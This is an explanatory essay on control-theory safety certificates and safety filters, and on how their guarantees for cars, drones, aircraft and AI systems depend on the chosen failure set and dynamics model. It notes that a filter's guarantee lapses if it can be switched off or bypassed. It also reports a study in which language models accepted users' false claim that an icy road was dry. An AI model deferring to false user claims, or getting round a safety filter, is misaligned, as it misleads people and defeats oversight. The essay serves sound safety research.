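# Safety certificates for AI: how the guarantee depends on the safe set and the model of the world

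## What a safety certificate proves, and on what conditions

A safety certificate is a mathematical function used to prove something about a system's future behaviour, usually that the system will stay within a stated set of conditions. The set might be a range of altitudes for an aircraft, or the space between two lane markings for a car. An engineer checks whether the function has certain properties, and if it does, a theorem guarantees the behaviour along every path that a mathematical model of the system allows. The method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback to steer machines and processes. Roboticists use it for walking robots, drones and cars, and some AI safety researchers would like the same kind of guarantee for far more general AI systems.

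*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight test of this method, in which software supervised the pilot of a modified F-16 fighter jet. Over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, the software enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and position in fourteen test scenarios. The pilot sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits, but they held in every test. The guarantee depends on the quality of three things the software's designers have to supply: a model of how the aircraft moves, a function that encodes the safety requirement, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight.

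### States, models and sets

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that a model needs to predict what comes next. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small vehicle on a race track. The vehicle's state is five numbers: two coordinates for its position, its heading, its speed and its rate of turn. The dynamics model is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action. Here the actions are changes of speed and turning rate, both within limits. The model does not include tyres, weight or road surface, so no proof based on it can account for a wet track.

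The failure set is the set of states that count as harm. For the race vehicle, it contains every state in which the vehicle has left the track or gone outside its bounds on speed or turning. People choose this set, and it is an input to the mathematics.

Some states outside the failure set are still unsafe because failure has become unavoidable. *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (Cosner, 2025) gives the example of a rock thrown off a cliff, with the requirement that it must not hit the ground. While the rock is in mid-air, the requirement is still met, but nothing can prevent the rock from hitting the ground. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such states irrecoverable. The safe set must exclude both these states and the failure set, and contain only states from which some course of action keeps the system inside the safe set forever.

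A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. This depends on both the set and the controller. For example, a lane may be forward invariant for a car with a competent driver but not for the same car with a drunk one. In control theory, "the system is safe" has a much narrower meaning than in everyday use. It means that a particular set, which excludes the failure set, is forward invariant under a particular model and controller.

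### From one moment to all later moments

Proving forward invariance directly would require following every possible path of the system forever. A certificate instead gives engineers a condition they can check state by state.

The reasoning is easiest to see when time moves in steps. Luo and Ma require three things of a function h that assigns a number to every state. It must be at least zero at the start, it must be below zero at every failure state, and whenever it is at least zero, it must still be at least zero one step later. The first and third conditions keep h at or above zero at every step, so by the second, the system never reaches a failure state. A function of this kind is a barrier certificate, and the states where h is at least zero form the safe set.

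In continuous time, the condition concerns the rate of change of h, because there is no next step. Mitio Nagumo proved the essential result in 1942, in a German-language paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The boundary of the safe set is where h equals zero. By Nagumo's theorem, the set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point of that boundary, provided h has a non-zero slope there. Any path out of the set would have to cross the boundary, where all motion points inwards or runs along the edge. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 to verify hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden switches. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) remark in *Control Barrier Functions* that Prajna and Jadbabaie seem to have rediscovered Nagumo's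 condition independently.

The Lyapunov function is an older relative of the barrier certificate and goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 work on the stability of motion. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path of the model. Cosner compares V to the height of a surface down which the system slides until it rests at the lowest point. The function proves that the system will return to the target, for example that an aircraft will settle back into level flight after a gust. Ames and colleagues relate the two kinds of function through a distinction that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew in 1977 for programs, between safety, meaning that bad things do not happen, and liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. Barrier certificates are used to prove safety, and Lyapunov functions to prove liveness. A Lyapunov function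 can also prove safety, because the system can never reach a state where V is higher than it was at the start. But it requires V to keep decreasing, which restricts the system far more than safety requires.

A barrier certificate applies to a system whose behaviour is already settled. A control barrier function applies to one that still has a choice of actions. The earliest version required that some action keep h from falling at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, refined the weaker condition that is now standard. At every safe state, some available action must satisfy

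dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number (in the general theory, an increasing function). Far inside the safe set h is large, and the condition lets it fall quickly. Near the boundary the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at the boundary itself it is zero, which is Nagumo's condition again. A short calculation shows why this is enough: a quantity that obeys the inequality can never drop below h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value and t the time since the start. That bound approaches zero without reaching it.

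This approach loses very little generality. Ames and colleagues report a converse theorem for closed and bounded sets with a regular boundary: if some well-behaved controller can keep the system inside the set, then h meets the condition for a suitable choice of α.

### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its state is two numbers, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. In the dynamics model, d decreases at the rate v, and v decreases at the rate u, where u is the braking applied, up to a maximum of a. The failure set contains every state with d below zero, in which the car has hit the obstacle.

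A first guess for h would be d itself. It fails, because a car one metre away at motorway speed has a positive d and no way to avoid the collision. Ames and colleagues describe a general recipe for something better. Pick an evasive manoeuvre, follow it forward in the model from the present state, and let h be the smallest distance to failure that occurs on the way. Here the manoeuvre is full braking. A car at speed v that brakes at a covers v²/(2a) before it stops, so the smallest distance is

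h = d − v²/(2a)

In words, h is the gap that would remain if the car braked as hard as it could from this moment on.

The rate of change of h follows from the two rules of the model. The first term changes at the rate −v. The second contributes +(v/a)u, because the speed falls at the rate u and with it the stopping distance. Together:

dh/dt = −v + (v/a)u = −v(1 − u/a)

Under full braking, u equals a and the bracket is zero. The distance and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Nagumo's condition therefore holds everywhere on the boundary, and braking can make the set of states with h at or above zero forward invariant.

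Suppose v is 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a is 8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 metres. At 30 metres from the obstacle, h is 30 − 25 = 5, and the car is certified safe. If it brakes fully, after one second it has slowed to 12 m/s and covered 16 metres. It is now 14 metres from the obstacle and needs 144/16 = 9 metres to stop, so h is still 5. After two and a half seconds, the car stops five metres from the obstacle.

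At 20 metres and the same speed, h is −5. No collision has happened yet, but the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s even with the brakes fully on. Like the rock in mid-air, this shows why the safe set has to be smaller than the set of collision-free states.

Published work uses the same form as this simple example. Ames, Xu and colleagues keep a car in its lane with a function equal to the car's distance from the lane's edge minus the square of its sideways speed divided by twice its maximum sideways acceleration. Their cruise control example shows what happens when the limits of the brakes are left out. They start from the rule of thumb that the gap to the car in front, in metres, should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. A controller built on that rule kept the gap in simulation, but only by accelerating and braking beyond the usual limits of comfort, because the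 set-up did not limit the force on the wheels. They then derived new barrier functions that ensure the car can always keep its distance within its braking limit.

### What a safety filter does with the certificate

A certificate by itself only describes which states are safe. To enforce safety, engineers build it into a safety filter, which sits between whatever chooses the actions and the machine that carries them out. Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that tests each proposed action, a fallback policy that can always keep the system in the safe set, and a rule for intervening when an action fails the test.

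For the car, the test is the inequality above. Rearranging it shows that the braking u must be at least a(1 − αh/v). The table gives this minimum at 20 m/s, with α set to 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Least braking that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | none, and the car may accelerate |
| 45 m | 20 m | none, but the car may not accelerate |
| 30 m | 5 m | 6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s², the maximum |
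| 20 m | −5 m | 10 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver |

If the driver at 30 metres is already braking at 7 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the driver is coasting, the filter brakes at 6 m/s², the smallest correction that passes. In the general formulation by Ames and colleagues, the computer solves an optimisation problem at every moment to find the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality. A larger α makes the filter more permissive at first and more abrupt later. With α at 4 per second, the coasting driver at 30 metres would still pass. The old rule that h must never fall would require full braking at any distance, even a kilometre out, so researchers gave it up.

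Another design, the switching filter, does nothing until the system reaches the boundary, then hands full control to the fallback. Wang and colleagues note that this is the least restrictive design in principle, though it can make the machine jerk back and forth if the driver keeps pushing towards the limit. The F-16 software instead blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, whose share rises smoothly from zero to one as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe region.

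None of these filters depends on how the proposed action was chosen. The same theorem holds whether the action comes from a human pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network that nobody understands. This is much of the appeal for AI, because proving something about the internal workings of a large neural network is extremely hard, while a filter only has to check the network's outputs.

### The guarantee and its premises

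The theorem itself requires a function h that satisfies the conditions in the model, and a start inside the safe set. Both are matters that a mathematician or a computer can in principle check. To get from there to the conclusion that the real system will do no harm takes four further premises:

1. The failure set contains every harm that matters.
2. The dynamics model covers everything that the real system can do.
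3. The state that the filter receives is the true state.
4. Every relevant action passes through the filter.

If all four hold, no harm occurs. If any of them is false, the proof may still be valid, but it does not guarantee that the real system will stay safe.

The car's failure set contains one harm, a collision with the obstacle ahead. It leaves out a collision with a lorry close behind, which a filter might cause by braking at 8 m/s² to avoid the obstacle. Cosner first defines a system as safe if it does no harm to itself or its environment, then replaces this ordinary-language definition with a region of the state space. All the later mathematics concerns that region. No theorem in the subject addresses whether the region captures the original definition, which is a question about the world.

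In the model, the car's brakes deliver 8 m/s² at once and on any surface, so a real car with weaker brakes may need more than the certified distance. Cosner lists drag, friction inside the motors and parts that bend as the usual omissions in robotics. The model can be imperfect, as long as its predictions always include what actually happens. Luo and Ma, for instance, use a model that predicts a range of possible next states, and they require h to stay at or above zero for every state in the range.

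Knowledge of the state depends on sensors. If the radar reads 30 metres and the true distance is 24, then h is really −1, and the filter treats an irrecoverable state as safe. The last premise fails if the driver can switch the filter off or if the accelerator has a second connection to the engine. In either case, the calculation no longer guarantees safety. Wang and colleagues therefore make it a condition of the guarantee that the filter rejects every proposed action that fails the monitor.

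Engineers know well that these guarantees depend on assumptions. Standard control barrier functions assume, among other things, that the safety requirement is compatible with the dynamics, that the model is exact and that the state is known. Cosner writes in his thesis that these three assumptions "rarely hold in real-world settings", and warns that when they fail, the result can be false confidence and catastrophic failure. He spends most of the thesis trying to relax them.

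These premises lead to what we can call the relocation claim, that a certificate moves the difficulty of ensuring safety into the safe set and the dynamics model rather than removing it. Later disputes about advanced AI are largely about whether this claim is true and how much it matters.

The claim that a certificate relocates the difficulty is true for the car, but it is not an objection there. Before anyone wrote down h, the question was whether this car could ever hit the obstacle, under any driver and after any sequence of actions. Afterwards, the questions are how far away the obstacle is and how well the brakes work, and a mechanic can answer both with instruments. The purpose of the certificate was to replace a hard question with ones that people know how to answer. The relocation claim becomes an objection only when the new questions are no easier than the old one. This happens when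 nobody can write down the harms as a set of states, or when the system to be modelled includes people, institutions and a machine that reasons about them. The claim therefore has to be judged case by case, and the car is about the most favourable case because everything relevant fits into two numbers.

### Finding a certificate is a separate problem

Even with the right failure set and the right model, someone still has to find a suitable h, and most systems have no neat formula like the car's. Cosner says specialists often consider this step the greatest challenge of the whole approach. It is easy to write a function that is positive where things are fine, but an adequate action must also exist at every point of the boundary, and that is hard to achieve. Numerical methods can compute very nearly the largest possible safe set, but Wang and colleagues recommend them only for systems with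 few state variables, because the computation required grows extremely fast with the number of variables. For larger systems they turn to neural networks that learn h. A learned h is open to doubt, and Luo and Ma, who train such networks, say explicitly that they do not aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee.

Finding h is a different problem from the one in the relocation claim, though the two are easily confused. More computing power or better search methods will help to find h, but they won't show whether the failure set left something out.

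*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can find barrier certificates, a task that normally takes an expert with a sense of which kind of formula might work. It contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables. Some are linear and others nonlinear, and some run in continuous time and others in discrete steps. For 68 of them, the model had to find a controller as well as a certificate.

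Each prompt states the dynamics, the set of starting states and the set of unsafe states. In one of the easier problems, the state has two variables, and each time step brings it a hundred times closer to the origin. The starting states form a small rectangle, and the unsafe states form another rectangle further out. The answer is a circle of radius about 0.7 around the origin, which encloses the starting rectangle and misses the unsafe one. Since every step moves the state inwards, no path can leave the circle.

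With a single prompt alone, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 17. Taheri and colleagues then built a procedure around the models. It looks up a similar problem it has already solved, prompts the model for a candidate, and tests the candidate on 5,000 sample points. It sends candidates that pass to solvers, which are programs that can prove that a formula has no counterexample anywhere. If the check fails, it returns the violated condition and the counterexample to the model for another attempt. With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 problems and GPT-4o solved 46.

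The gain is possible because wrong certificates do no harm if a reliable checker rejects them, so a language model that often guesses wrong can still be useful. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate the search, and newer models may well do better, since both models are old by the standards of late 2026. But the solvers only check a candidate against the sets and dynamics in the prompt. They can't check whether these match the real world, and a benchmark that supplies both can't measure how hard they are to get right.

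The ten unsolved problems had complicated dynamics that combined trigonometric and exponential terms. In some, the model never produced a function that met all the conditions. In others, it produced a candidate, but the solvers ran out of time before they could determine whether it was valid.

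## The safe set: how a correct proof can protect the wrong thing

People can define the failure set incorrectly and still write a correct proof. Discussions of this problem are often confusing because "safe" can refer to four different sets.

The harmful states are those in which real harm occurs, whether or not anyone thought of them. The failure set is someone's attempt to specify those states. The recoverable set is the largest set of states from which the system can avoid the failure set forever, given the dynamics model and the limits on the system's actions. The certificate's safe set contains the states where h is at least zero. It lies inside the recoverable set and is usually smaller, because the recoverable set is hard to compute or engineers want a margin.

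The car in the earlier example drives towards an obstacle at 20 m/s with brakes that deliver 8 m/s². If the engineer distrusts the brakes and writes h as if they delivered only 6 m/s², then h = d − v²/12. At 20 m/s, the recoverable set begins 25 metres from the obstacle, but the safe set now begins at about 33 metres.

| Distance to obstacle | In the failure set? | Recoverable? | In the safe set? |
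|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | no | yes | yes |
| 30 m | no | yes | no |
| 20 m | no | no | no |
| below 0 m | yes | no | no |

At 20 metres, the car can no longer stop in time, as in the earlier calculation. At 30 metres it could still stop, but the certificate doesn't cover it because of the margin. The table has no column for harmful states. If a child stands two metres in front of the obstacle, the table stays the same, because the state contains only the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The car can creep forward until it touches the child while h remains positive.

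A valid proof guarantees that the safe set lies inside the recoverable set and that both lie outside the failure set, but not that the failure set matches the real harms. If the failure set is too small, the system works normally until somebody gets hurt, so this error is harder to notice than an overly small safe set, which makes a car brake too early and its owner complain.

Even a sensible failure set doesn't directly give a set that a controller can maintain. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, simulated a car that has to keep its lane on icy, wet and dry roads. Their safe states are those in which

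φ = 1 − (e/e_max)²

is at least zero, where e is the car's sideways distance from the centre line and e_max is the largest distance allowed. The car's state has twelve variables, including its heading, its sideways speed and the speed of each wheel, but the formula uses only one of them. A car in the middle of the lane that is sliding towards the verge gets the best possible score. Wang, Deng and colleagues report that standard control barrier constraints built on this function have no solution. They therefore estimate the probability that the car will stay within the limit over a stretch of future time, and constrain that probability instead.

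### Ways of getting the set wrong

The simplest mistake is to leave out a harm. The lane-keeping set does not account for other traffic, so a car that follows the centre line into the back of a stopped lorry stays within the set. That omission is acceptable in a study of lane keeping, but it would be a serious mistake to read the result as a guarantee of safe driving.

People also replace the harm with something easier to measure. Developers of automated cars often count disengagements, when a human safety driver has to take over. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, object that this measures "almost an accident" rather than an accident. Disengagements may not be correlated with accidents in the rare, difficult situations that matter most, and a car tested on empty roads can have no disengagements at all.

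A safe set can also cover too short a time. Wang, Deng and colleagues compared their method with two controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and enforce the lane limit only over those steps. On icy roads, both failed to keep the lane when they planned 10 steps ahead and succeeded with 20. With the shorter plan, a controller can satisfy all its constraints and still reach a state from which it can't stay in the lane through the next bend.

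Requirements change, too. If a town lowers a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, a certificate for the old limit is still mathematically correct, but a car that satisfies it can now break the law. Many requirements change less visibly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their safety rules on the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They note that what counts as reasonable depends on social norms, which change over time and which courts clarify gradually by ruling on past accidents.

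The opposite mistake is to define the safe set so strictly that only inaction qualifies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car in the middle of a motorway, with other vehicles on every side, cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. If its designers forbid every state from which a collision could follow, the car can never use a road with more than two lanes, which the researchers say "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

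### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a guarantee about blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye responded by changing what they wanted to guarantee. An automated car that follows their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It may still be involved in accidents that others cause.

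The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. The first is not to hit anyone from behind. The others concern reckless cutting in, right of way, poor visibility, and the duty to avoid any accident that one can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, they derive the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

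Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a_acc until it responds and then brakes at only b_min. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

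Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the rear car takes half a second to respond. During that time it accelerates at 2 m/s² (a_acc), and then it brakes at 4 m/s² (b_min), while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² (b_max). The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and about 55 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required gap is about 40 metres.

In the model, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. The rear car must then respond, but a collision can still be avoided. The car may accelerate at no more than a_acc for the response time, and then must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction over these dangerous episodes. A rear-end crash can only happen during an episode, and each episode starts with a gap of d_min, which is enough for both cars to stop without touching,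 so no episode can end in a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover to check the collision-free property for motion along the road, and also fed counterexamples from simulation back into the formal model.

The proof assumes that the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the rear car may hit it despite doing everything the model requires. Under the model's definition, the rear car did not cause this accident, so the written failure set excludes it even though people can be hurt. The failure set is deliberately narrower than the set of harmful states.

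Raising b_max narrows this gap but makes the car less useful. In the limit, the rear car has to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, which in the example means a following distance of 65 metres and makes normal traffic impossible. Since no calculation can determine the right compromise, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a logical analysis of the model, makes the related point that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

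The relocation claim is true here, since part of the difficulty of safe driving has moved into a few numbers that engineers can't settle alone. The move is still useful because a regulator, a carmaker and a victims' association would find it much easier to argue productively about how hard a driver should expect the car in front to brake than about whether the software as a whole drives carefully.

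### ACAS Xu: ten properties and a collision

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It receives the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises its own aircraft to do nothing or to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In an early prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

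In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced an algorithm that can prove statements about such networks. They tested it on ten properties, each consisting of a range of inputs and a condition the output must meet for every input in that range. Four properties applied to many networks, and the other six applied to one network each.

| Property | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
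| 1 | Score for "do nothing" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and slow | proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2 | "Do nothing" never gets the worst score in similar conditions | proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4 | Never advise "do nothing" if the intruder is close and directly ahead | proved for all 42 networks tested |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | Give a specific piece of advice in a specific region | each proved for the one network tested |
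| 7 | No strong turn if vertical separation is large | no answer in time |
| 8 | Only "do nothing" or "weak left" after a previous "weak left", in one region | false |

These proofs cover every input in a continuous range, which testing cannot do, but they do not prove that the aircraft will not collide. Property 3, for example, covers head-on encounters only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder flies at 960 or faster. At those speeds the two meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time, and aviation counts anything under 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision. If the aircraft are already at the same altitude, property 3 therefore guarantees a sensible response only when it is too late to avoid a near mid-air collision.

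Katz and colleagues left proving collision avoidance to future work. Bak and Tran (2022) took up the problem in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analysed the closed loop, in which the networks give advice, the aircraft turns, and the new positions become the next input. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

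The method works backwards from all the near-collision states. It divides them into about 1.27 million pieces and calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier for each piece. It then runs the networks on rounded versions of those earlier states to see which would have produced the advice that leads to the near-collision. It repeats this until no earlier state is left or a chain of these states reaches a permitted starting position. If no chain reaches a starting position, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks.

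Bak and Tran usually found a real near-collision in under a minute. In one encounter, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is slow and a near-collision follows. They suggest that a longer range might fix this by letting the system react earlier. They do not establish whether better advice at that point could have prevented the near-collision, so the state may have been recoverable.

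They found another case more worrying. A fast intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path. The networks then command a turn that takes the aircraft back into that path. This would barely affect the usual measure of such systems, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system across many simulated encounters. A system can do well by that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

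Simulation also missed whole regions of failure. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the two aircraft started at different altitudes. The few near-collisions all involved an aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower, but the backward analysis found one at 964. Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions, such as when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, or when its speed was fixed at 200 and the intruder's at 185. Even then, the proofs covered only the version with rounded inputs.

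The harm in this case can be described briefly and fairly well as "less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude". Researchers checked other properties first because they had tools for analysing a single run of a network but not the whole loop. Better verification closed that gap within five years, so we can learn little from ACAS Xu about harms that can't be described exactly.

### Who writes the set, and what could reveal an omission

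An accident can reveal any kind of omission from the failure set, but waiting for accidents is slow and harmful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that if a car has an accident once in N hours on average, a test of N hours has at least a 13 per cent chance of showing none. They estimate that a fleet of automated cars would have to drive 30 billion miles to demonstrate their target rate of one fatality per billion hours, and would have to start again after each change to the planning software. The people who write the failure set therefore need ways to find its gaps before accidents happen.

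Experts wrote the ten properties for ACAS Xu, and Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated property 2. The behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. That judgement may well have been right, but the counterexample only established that the networks conflicted with the property, and a person had to decide which was wrong. If a property is missing from the list, verification can't reveal even a conflict, because there is nothing for the system to violate.

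Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a partial remedy in software engineering, which is to translate what users want into specifications that a computer can check. He stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

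An automated test found the gap by changing the outputs in examples of correct behaviour so that they were wrong, then checking whether the specification rejected them. Engineers could test a failure set in the same way, by collecting states from accident reports and checking that the set contains each one. This would catch the child in front of the obstacle if a similar accident had happened before. Engineers could also collect ordinary, harmless states and check that the set contains none of them. Lahiri acknowledges that the automated test needs thorough examples, and that the altered outputs have to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

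Another option is to ask the people affected. Regulators would do this for the public as a whole when setting b_max. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, does it for individual programmers. It generates several programs from the same request, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For the two lists, it might ask whether an element that appears twice in both should appear twice in the result. In a small study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated 84 per cent of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40 per cent without it.

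People are often better at judging a concrete case than at writing a general rule, so asking them about cases is a promising way to elicit a safe set. But TiCoder only asks a question when its candidates disagree. If they all leave out the same harm, the user is never asked about it. Consulting people with different interests helps more, because a cyclist and a lorry driver are unlikely to overlook the same things.

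Agreeing on the wording may not be enough either. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, point out that one run of an AI agent can be recorded as several different event logs, and that monitors reading those logs may give different results on whether the agent broke its specification. This problem is likely to be severe for requirements such as "people can still correct the system".

Engineers have also begun to let language models define the safe set. In the main experiments by Wang, Deng and colleagues, a model reads a driver's instruction and chooses e_max from three permitted values. A request for aggressive driving calls for a larger value, which lets the car stray further from the centre line with the same probability of staying "safe". A survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), warns more generally that setting a controller's parameters through language gives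 up the formal guarantees of classical predictive control. Engineers have no existing list of harmful states for language models' own outputs, so *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns the constraints from labelled examples.

In a further experiment, Wang, Deng and colleagues had language models write the barrier function itself. The prompt set three conditions: the function must be at least zero at the centre of the lane, and at most zero at the limit on either side. One of the functions they list is

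φ₁ = exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1

This function meets all three conditions, but it is negative everywhere except at the exact centre, so the safe set shrinks to a line that no real car could follow. This may be a misprint, since the paper reports that all four listed functions encode the same requirement and produced identical driving. Either way, checking the three conditions would not have revealed the error. The conditions also allow the opposite error, a safe set that is too large. The prompt gives cos(πe/(2e_max)) as a working example, but this function becomes positive again when the car is between three and five times the permitted distance from the centre, so those positions count as safe.

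Checking more points would expose both faults but not the stopped lorry, because the prompt allows the function to depend only on e and e_max. A language model's training data cover many more kinds of accident than any one engineer has seen, so a model might be good at suggesting harms that a draft leaves out, but an experiment that fixes the variables in advance can't test this.

In the same study, driving exposed errors about the road but not errors about the safe set. In one test, users insisted that an icy road was dry. The language models accepted the claim and gave initial friction estimates between 0.82 and 0.90, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. The car measured the friction as it drove, and the estimate fell to about 0.35. The car has no comparable measurement for e_max, and the model is prompted to change that value only when the user explicitly asks.

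## The dynamics model: when an error weakens the guarantee and when it voids it

Suppose the car from the earlier braking example meets the same obstacle on a wet road. The car is 30 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, so h = d − v²/16 equals 5 and the car is inside the safe set. The model assumes that full braking slows the car by 8 m/s², but on the wet surface it slows the car by only 4 m/s². The car needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully and immediately, it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 30), or about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h).

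The proof is correct for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², but this car brakes less hard on the wet road. In the model, full braking holds h constant. On the wet road, h falls by half a metre for every metre the car travels, reaching −10 at the obstacle. The safety filter uses the same model, so it reacts too late. With α at 1 per second, it lets a driver hold a steady 20 m/s until the obstacle is 45 metres away, which is already too close to stop in the wet.

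Some errors in the dynamics model only weaken the guarantee, by an amount that engineers can calculate in advance. If every error voided it, certificates would be of little use outside mathematics, because no dynamics model is exact.

### Errors with a known bound

Suppose engineers want a drone filming a wall to stay at least three metres away from it. They let h be the drone's distance from a line three metres in front of the wall. In their model, there is no wind and the drone moves at exactly the commanded speed. The condition dh/dt ≥ −αh then limits the speed of approach to αh. With α at 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is four metres from the line, up to 1 m/s at two metres, and not at all at the line. If it crosses the line, h becomes negative and the filter makes it retreat.

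Now add a wind that pushes the drone towards the wall at up to 1 m/s. Call the largest change that the error can make to the rate of h ε, so here ε = 1 m/s. The effect on the guarantee follows in four steps:

1. The filter ensures that the rate predicted by the model is at least −αh.
2. The real rate differs from the prediction by at most ε, so dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε.
3. Let g = h + ε/α. Adding a constant doesn't affect the rate of change, and −αh − ε is the same as −αg, so dg/dt ≥ −αg.
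4. This is the original condition with g in place of h. If g starts at or above zero, it therefore stays there, which means that h never falls below −ε/α.

With these numbers, −ε/α is −2 metres, so the wind can push the drone two metres past the line, leaving it one metre from the wall. At that point the filter commands a retreat at 1 m/s, which cancels the wind. Control theorists call this input-to-state safety, meaning that the system stays in a set that grows with the disturbance and shrinks back to the original when the disturbance disappears. The enlarged set is useful only if it does not overlap the failure set. If the engineers had drawn their line one metre from the wall, the same bound would allow a collision.

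Engineers who want to keep the original line can add a margin, ε. A robust control barrier function requires dh/dt ≥ −αh + ε in the model, so that the real rate is still at least −αh in the strongest wind the engineers allow for. The drone can then approach the line at no more than αh − ε, so on a calm day it stops two metres short and films the wall from five metres instead of three. If the engineers allow for a wind of 4 m/s, it stops eight metres short.

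The margin also requires that the drone be able to retreat at speed ε when it reaches the line. If the wind can reach 12 m/s and the drone's top speed is 10 m/s, it can't do this, and a steady 12 m/s wind will eventually carry it into the wall from any starting distance. The robust safe set is then empty for any choice of h. The −ε/α bound has the same requirement, because the drone must be able to carry out the filter's commands in the strip beyond the line.

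The car on the wet road fails this requirement. Its h already assumes full braking, so once h falls below zero, no action in the model can raise it. The engineer has to build the reserve into h by defining it with the weakest braking the car might have.

| Weakest braking allowed for | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed 30 m from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 21.9 m/s (79 km/h) |
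| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m | 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 0 m/s² | no distance is enough | 0 m/s |

A certificate based on the second row holds on both wet and dry roads, but it slows the car even on dry days. The last row allows for complete brake failure, so only a parked car satisfies it. Cosner developed methods that are robust to bounded errors in both the dynamics and the measurements, and he reports that these methods often make robots so conservative that performance suffers.

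### When the model leaves something out

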